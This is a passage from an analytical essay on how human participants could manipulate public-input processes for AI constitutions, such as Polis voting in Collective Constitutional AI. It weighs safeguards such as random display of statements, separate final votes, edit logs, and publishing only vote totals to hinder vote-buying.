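Polis's usual formula lets early voters hide a rival's statement by clicking "pass", but showing statements at random prevents this. The protection is stronger if participants can vote only on the statements they are given. The 18 attackers in the blocking example would then be too few.

Random display gives splitting an advantage, because ten paraphrases of an idea get ten times as much exposure as one statement. It also collects as many votes on statements with little chance of passing as on promising ones, which leaves fewer votes for statements near the cut-off.

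Late statements still get fewer votes unless organisers close proposals before voting starts. This puts all statements on equal terms and stops people from timing their submissions strategically. However, participants then can't propose statements in response to what they read while voting. They also have to come back for the vote, and few Polis participants return for a second session. Organisers could pay them to return or recruit a second sample.

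### A final vote on the text

A vote on the finished text, which neither Huang and colleagues nor OpenAI describe, would let participants reject bad mergers and slanted wording.

But in a single vote on the whole text, people can't reject individual principles. An organiser could add five unpopular principles to 70 popular ones, and people might accept all 75 if the alternative were the developer's own list. Whoever decides what happens after a "no" vote can therefore influence the result. If approval requires a large majority, a minority that prefers the developer's list can also block the public's list.

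Organisers could avoid much of this problem by holding separate votes on the principles they have changed most. Collective Constitutional AI had 34 merged principles, about as many as the votes each participant cast, so with the same effort in a second round, everyone could have voted on all of them, giving each about 1,000 votes. Organisers could show the original statements beside the new wording. If they asked a new random sample, attackers who had joined the first round would be unlikely to vote in the second.

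### Public data and edit logs

Published votes and a log of edits help outsiders detect manipulation, though they do not prevent it. Huang and colleagues released their data and code. A full log would also record every deleted, merged or reworded statement and the reason for the change. It would be most useful if the organisers published their rules in advance, so that outsiders could check each edit against them.

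Beltoft and colleagues oppose silent edits and want constitutions to record losing positions. If the same group loses revision after revision, a record of its proposals can reveal a pattern that a list of accepted rules would hide. They would also include minority versions in the constitution, with the same standing as the main text. A group that cannot win a vote might then still get its version into the document and hope that a developer uses it.

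Publishing individual ballots can make it easier to buy votes, even if the data contain no names. A buyer could ask a participant to vote in a particular pattern on ten unimportant statements, then find that pattern in the data and check how she voted on the statement the buyer cared about. With three possible votes on each statement, ten statements allow 59,049 patterns, enough to single out one of 1,002 people. Organisers could prevent this by publishing only the totals for each statement, but outsiders could not then recalculate the opinion groups that the consensus scores depend on.
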